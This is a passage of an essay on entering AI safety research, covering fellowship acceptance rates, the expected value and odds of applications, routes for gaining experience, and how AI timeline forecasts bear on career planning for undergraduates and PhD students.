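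Manifund used this example to argue for its own programme, and one spectacular success is weak evidence about the typical seed grant. Zurek guesses that founders start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact, but found no solid data on this or on whether the field lacks founders. A new organisation also needs a leader, who may be the kind of person existing teams want as a supervisor. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that if the aim is only to employ more people, big organisations such as Anthropic and FAR AI can already hire them. The critic expected inexperienced founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd replied that they knew of only two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

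On this evidence, a funder that wants juniors to become independent workers should start by funding experienced people to supervise them at an employer, and add research managers wherever mentors say they are short of time. New organisations are worth backing when the founder already has a research direction and can manage the first few hires. Funding more places for juniors should come last for now, except in fields such as AI security, where Zurek found strong demand and few programmes.

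That order could change if programmes published better records. A funder could require every programme it supports to report what each fellow is doing a year after finishing, with separate counts for jobs, grants, degrees and people it couldn't trace. If most fellows who looked for a job had found one, the case for paying for more places would be much stronger.

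## Deciding when to apply and where to gain experience first

Until programmes publish what each fellow is doing a year later, applicants have to plan without knowing how most people like them end up. The people about whom least is known are those no programme accepts.

### What happens to people who can't get in

The obvious drawback is delay. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum guide, estimates that moving into AI safety full-time takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case. This is one writer's estimate and isn't based on data. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes how its writer spent about seven months of 2025 mostly applying for jobs and fellowships before switching to offering help directly to existing projects.

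There is some data on the other effects, but it nearly all describes people who got into at least one programme.

| Effect | Best evidence | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Applying again | About 26% of MATS applicants for summer 2026 had applied before | Measured |
| Repeated fellowships | 21.5% of 647 fellows had done at least one other, about half of them afterwards | Measured from LinkedIn, so some are missing |
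| Short grants | A third of one small MATS group were independent researchers after their extension | Measured once, without saying who paid them |
| A PhD | 22% of the same group were doing one | Measured once; some may have planned it anyway |
| Work outside safety | About 4.5% of fellows were at frontier companies but not on safety teams | Rough estimate |
| Leaving the field | Individual stories | Personal accounts only |

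The second and fifth rows come from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and the discussion below it. The evidence about people who never got in is anecdotal. One forum commenter knew many who were working as software engineers or living on short grants while they built up their skills, but had lost track of anyone who stopped engaging with AI safety altogether. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, which concerns non-technical work, describes a career mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Stories like these don't show even roughly what share of rejected applicants leave the field.

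### Acceptance rates and what they count

Kidd's figure of 4.3% for MATS in summer 2025 counts everyone who began the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. Both rates are consistent with other records, since 98 fellows out of the 1,454 completed applications in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* is 6.7%. The rates also imply that around 800 people started an application and didn't finish it.

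| Programme and round | Who is counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | Applicants, stage not specified | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | Everyone who began the first stage | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | People who completed all stages | About 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applicants, of whom 126 got offers | 5.7% |
| Pivotal, typical round | Applicants | About 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | More than 2,000 applications for 32 places | At most 1.6% |
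| SPAR, autumn 2025 | Applicants, by number of projects they applied to | 13–33% |

The summer 2026 figure comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The closest comparison is the 4.3% acceptance rate a year earlier, so MATS may have become slightly easier to get into, although it redesigned its selection process in between. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, shortlists applicants using a written form, then gives them a video interview, a work task and a personal interview. A member of its team guessed that acceptance rates across the field had barely changed in two years because the number of places had grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives acceptance rates below 3% for many research fellowships.

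Applications also take time. One applicant who kept a record spent 22 hours on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS turned them down, but they spent 39 hours on six other programmes and got offers from Astra, ERA and SPAR. The total comes to about 20 hours per offer, but this applicant already had a first-author paper and an internship in testing AI systems for weaknesses, so most people should expect to spend more hours per offer.

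MATS and Pivotal have since shortened their applications. Pivotal's main form now takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

### Whether one application is worth the time

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats an application as a bet. Its calculation amounts to:

value = P × (F + I − A) + V − C

P is the chance of getting in, F is the stipend and benefits, and I is what the applicant thinks the training, contacts and impact are worth. A is what they would earn otherwise, V is the value of what they learn by applying, and C is the cost of their time.

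In Pivotal's example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of winning a fellowship, which they value at £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits. They would otherwise earn £3,000, so the fellowship is worth an extra £12,500 to them. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 each, and Pivotal adds £10 for the information gained. The application is therefore worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. If applying took 22 hours, the time would cost £440, the expected loss would be £180, and the undergraduate would need a 3.4% chance to break even. In practice the loss would be smaller, because people rejected early never reach the later tests.

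Pivotal benefits from having more applicants, and its result depends heavily on the £8,000 figure, which each person has to guess. A reader also objected that many applicants already send as many applications as they have energy for, so applying means giving up another application, perhaps to a programme more likely to take them, rather than free time.

### The odds from several applications

If someone makes n applications, each with the same chance p of success, and the results are independent, their chance of at least one offer is:

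chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Eight applications with a 5% chance of success each give a 34% chance of at least one success, which falls to 22% if each has a 3% chance. Eight applications would take roughly 70 hours at the logged applicant's average of about nine hours each.

The true chance is usually lower because the results aren't independent. An applicant applies to all eight programmes with the same CV, referees and research record, so a weakness that puts off one reviewer will often put off others. MATS and Astra also let applicants reuse the same coding-test score.

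If 20 of every 100 applicants have a 21% chance at each programme and the other 80 have a 1% chance, the average chance is 5%. After eight applications, 85% of the strong group and 8% of the rest have an offer. That is 23% of all applicants, compared with 34% if everyone had a 5% chance at each programme.

SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. These figures allow a rough check of whether the results of a person's applications are independent. Taking the middle of each range, 13% from 1.5 applications implies about 9% per application. If results were independent, 31% of people would be accepted with four applications and 52% with eight, well above the actual 20% and 33%. The check isn't conclusive, because the gap almost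 disappears if most of the first group sent two applications and most of the last group sent six.

Applying to several programmes still helps, especially if they look for different things, as with the applicant who did not get into MATS but got into Astra and ERA. The choice of project matters too, since SPAR's most popular project that autumn received 249 applications and its least popular received five. But if everyone sends twice as many applications for the same number of places, acceptance rates halve and nobody is better off.

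### What a rejection tells an applicant

In the example with two groups, an applicant who doesn't know which group they belong to can learn a little from each result.

| Rejections so far | Chance of being in the strong group | Chance that the next application succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 9% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 4% | 1.8% |

An applicant can therefore learn almost nothing from one rejection but a lot from eight in a row. The figures hold only if the applicant hasn't changed between applications. Someone who has finished a serious project since the fourth rejection is applying with a different record, so the earlier rejections are weaker evidence about them.

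Applicants can learn more from the stage at which a programme rejects them than from the rejection itself. In summer 2026, 212 MATS applicants failed the first screening and another 1,187 failed the second, when MATS scored their research, technical and other skills. Of the 804 who reached the final stage, mentors left 615 unranked, and 63 ended up on the waiting list. Those 63 had persuaded at least one mentor to rank them, so they came close to an offer. In the analysis of MATS selection, mentors almost never ranked finalists with the lowest scores. An applicant who keeps failing early has good reason to improve their record before trying again.

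MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. The commentary plays down the difference among finalists in empirical research, but it was still large, at 25.9% against 14.6%. This doesn't prove that reapplying raises a person's chances, because people who came close are probably more likely to reapply than those who were rejected early, and the application form didn't ask how far anyone had got the previous time.

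A rejection is also weak evidence of whether someone would be a good researcher, because application scores at MATS only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. The applicant may just lack a specific skill. SPAR's mentors, for example, choose their own participants and often want one skill in particular, such as economics or a certain programming language.

Applicants can't infer much from an invitation to reapply. A forum writer who gathered rejection letters from more than 20 organisations found that almost all of them included one. A few programmes, including MATS and the training camp ML4Good, send different letters to people at different stages or with different problems, and those letters are worth reading closely.

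### Four ways to gain experience

People who aren't ready, or who keep getting rejected, have to decide where to learn to work more independently. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* describes two common kinds of newcomer, scientists who can do research but have written little code and engineers who can build software but have never chosen a research question. The sensible route is usually the one that teaches the skills they lack.

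The table is a judgment based on what each kind of work involves, since no study has followed similar people along all four routes.

| Route | What it adds to independence | Cost | Risk of not returning to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply now | A finished project and a mentor's reference, for those who get in | Tens of hours of applications, often for nothing | Low after an offer; repeated rejection may drive people away |
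| Two years in machine-learning engineering | Practice at finishing reliable work in a team, but little at choosing questions | Two years, with a good salary | High pay, promotion and new commitments make it hard to leave |
| PhD | The most practice at choosing, scoping and finishing research | Three to six years on a low income | The supervisor's subject may become the student's career |
| Research assistantship | Frequent feedback from a researcher, but on someone else's question | Often a year or more at modest pay | Low in a safety group, higher elsewhere |

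Two years of engineering work are most useful to a scientist who can't yet write reliable code. Now that AI agents write much of the routine code, the best preparation is a job that involves designing systems and checking agents' work.

A PhD best matches what employers mean by independence, but it is a slow way to qualify for roles. SPAR typically accepts mentors with at least as much safety research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. This is only an entry requirement, but under it several years of a PhD count for roughly as much as several months at MATS.

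Extra years of experience outside AI safety don't guarantee a job in the field later. The experienced career changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* called moving into AI safety the most complicated transition they had ever made, although few of them wanted research roles.

The routes can also overlap, because SPAR and similar programmes are part-time. Ten hours a week for 50 weeks is 500 hours, slightly more than a 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week. Someone with a job or a degree to finish can get about as much practice within a year, but without daily contact with other researchers.

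### How long the work will matter

Anyone who spends years preparing is relying on human safety researchers still being useful afterwards. Two forecasts published on 10 November 2026 differ on whether they will be.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs, even if the humans were the best in the world. The forecast draws on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made some modelling errors.

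In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also regard AI as transformative, but they argue that the pace of change will depend on people and organisations, which will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

Both forecasts could be right, because one is about research inside AI companies and the other is about society. AI might replace most human researchers in 2027 while hospitals, courts and regulators take another decade to adapt. A junior who wants to run experiments at a frontier company should therefore give more weight to the first forecast, and one who hopes to audit AI systems or help institutions use them safely should give more to the second.

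Neither group says how long a new researcher's work will remain useful, so take two years as a fast case and fifteen as a slow one. If H is the number of useful years from now and D is the number of years spent preparing, a detour is worthwhile only if it multiplies the person's expected yearly contribution by more than:

threshold = H / (H − D)

An applicant's expected contribution depends partly on their chance of getting into the field at all, so gaining experience elsewhere first can increase it by making them better at the work or easier to hire.

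| Time spent preparing | 2 useful years | 5 useful years | 15 useful years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 2 years | Never worthwhile | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 3 years | Never worthwhile | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 years | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 1.50 |

Someone who spends the first two of fifteen years in engineering, then works in AI safety, needs to be only 15% more useful to make up for the delay. But if 30% of the people who take that route never come back to safety, the rest must be about 65% more useful (1.15 divided by 0.7). The risk of not returning can easily matter more than the delay.

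The table counts preparation as contributing nothing to AI safety. A PhD on a safety question contributes from its first results, so it can be worth starting even in the two-year case. The table also weights every year equally. Someone who thinks the most important questions will be settled in the next two years should prefer short routes, even if they expect to be employable for fifteen.

Few people are certain of either case. Someone who gives each a 50% chance expects 8.5 useful years if they start now and 6.5 after a two-year detour, so the threshold is 1.31. The threshold for a five-year PhD is 1.70.

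The forecasts also change faster than any of these plans. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all the project's forecasters thought it likely in 2027. Earlier in the year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same forecaster had moved the date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. A plan with a decision point every six or twelve months will be easier to adapt to such changes than one whose benefits come only in year five.

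### A final-year undergraduate

Suppose a computer science student will graduate next summer. They program well in Python and have repeated one published experiment, but have no paper of their own.

Junior applicants are eligible for more programs than they might think. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python as the main technical requirement for the cohort expected to start in January 2027. But eligible applicants may not be competitive. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs*, the typical person accepted to a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference or something equivalent, though the guide describes this as anecdotal.

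If a student applied to five full-time fellowships with a 3% chance of an offer from each, the chance of at least one offer would be 14% if the results were independent, and perhaps 10% in practice. At nine hours each, the applications would take about 45 hours. Applying to six or more SPAR projects has much better odds, judging by the 33% success rate in autumn 2025. The student should apply to both before graduating, and to research assistantships and ordinary engineering jobs at the same time, because they will probably have no full-time fellowship by the summer.

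The plan so far is the same whether the student expects to have two useful years or fifteen. It differs if they don't get a fellowship. A student who expects only two years should choose a research assistantship in a safety group over a better-paid engineering job, and shouldn't start a PhD on another subject. If they can find only an engineering job, they should immediately start spending ten hours a week on safety research.

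If a student has fifteen years to work with, a demanding engineering job is a good choice, and they may learn more from it than from an assistantship spent only tidying data. They don't need to wait two years before applying again. An application after twelve months takes a few evenings and shows whether the year has helped. It also keeps them in touch with the field, so they are less likely to drift away.

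### A second-year PhD student

Suppose someone is in the second year of a machine-learning PhD on image compression, with three years left, a steady stipend and one published paper.

With fifteen useful years left, a student who finishes the thesis as planned before applying would need to become at least 25% more useful to make up for the three-year delay. Three more years of choosing and finishing research could well achieve that, so completing the degree is reasonable. If only two useful years were left, the student would graduate too late.

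The student's best first step is to ask whether the thesis can change direction. A supervisor might accept, for example, a chapter on detecting hidden information in a model's internal activity. The student would then spend the remaining years doing safety research and building a publication record, which would mostly remove the delay whichever forecast is right.

If the supervisor refuses, the student can ask for leave and apply to fellowships that last three or four months. With a 10% chance at each of four programmes, the chance of at least one offer would be 34% if the outcomes were independent, but is perhaps 25% in practice. A fellowship can also lead to a job. Built In reports that 25–50% of earlier Anthropic fellows received a full-time offer from the company. The student keeps the PhD place while on leave, so a failed attempt sets them back by one term.

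The student should resign only once they have a job or at least a year of funding. A twelve-week fellowship isn't enough to replace three years of guaranteed income. Someone convinced that only two years remain could accept more risk, but even they would gain little by resigning before they have an offer.

### Who can afford to wait unpaid

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends giving up on applications and working directly on whatever seems most useful, without waiting for permission. It limits the advice to people who can motivate themselves and have enough financial security. Its writer had support from CEEALAR, also called the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and accommodation.

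Volunteering can lead to a job. One person who had encouraged the post described handing over an organisation that maintains AI safety resources to a volunteer who had helped competently for a while. Volunteering gives an organisation the long sample of real work that employers say they need. But it favours people who can work unpaid, and the writer on generalist careers suspected that the field selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who would contribute most.

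A commenter on *Stop Applying* advised having at least six months' more savings than the plan requires, and preferably a year's. Someone who spends $2,500 a month and plans to go six months without pay would need $30,000, or $45,000 with the extra year's savings. Few new graduates have that much without help from their family. People with children, other dependants, large debts or a visa that depends on work or study mostly can't consider going unpaid.

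The same commenter advised against unpaid independent work as a first job, because most people learn basic working habits from having a manager for at least six months. For most juniors, paid work with four to eight hours a week for research is safer. Those who need to do research full-time can apply for career-transition grants from Coefficient Giving or BlueDot before they resign.

### Signs that a plan is failing

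A plan is easier to judge by standards set before it began, because someone who has spent two years on a route will be tempted to spend a third. These warning signs are suggestions based on what employers look for, mainly finished work and evidence of independence.

| Plan | Warning sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Applying now | After a year, every programme still rejects the applicant at an early stage, and they have no new finished project | Stop applying for six months and finish one |
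| Engineering job | Six months pass without any safety work or contact with people in the field | Join a part-time project and fix a date for the next application |
| PhD | A year from now, the supervisor still chooses every question, or the thesis can't move closer to safety | Change topic or supervisor, or take leave |
| Research assistantship | After a year, no part of the project is the assistant's own | Ask to lead one experiment, or move |
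| Unpaid work | Savings fall to the reserve | Take paid work and continue part-time |

Applicants rejected at a late stage, however, should keep applying and ask their interviewers what would have changed the decision. About 16% of the people who reached the final stage at MATS in summer 2026 received an offer. Someone with a 16% chance at each of three such stages would have about a 60% chance of ending the year without an offer, even if the results were independent.
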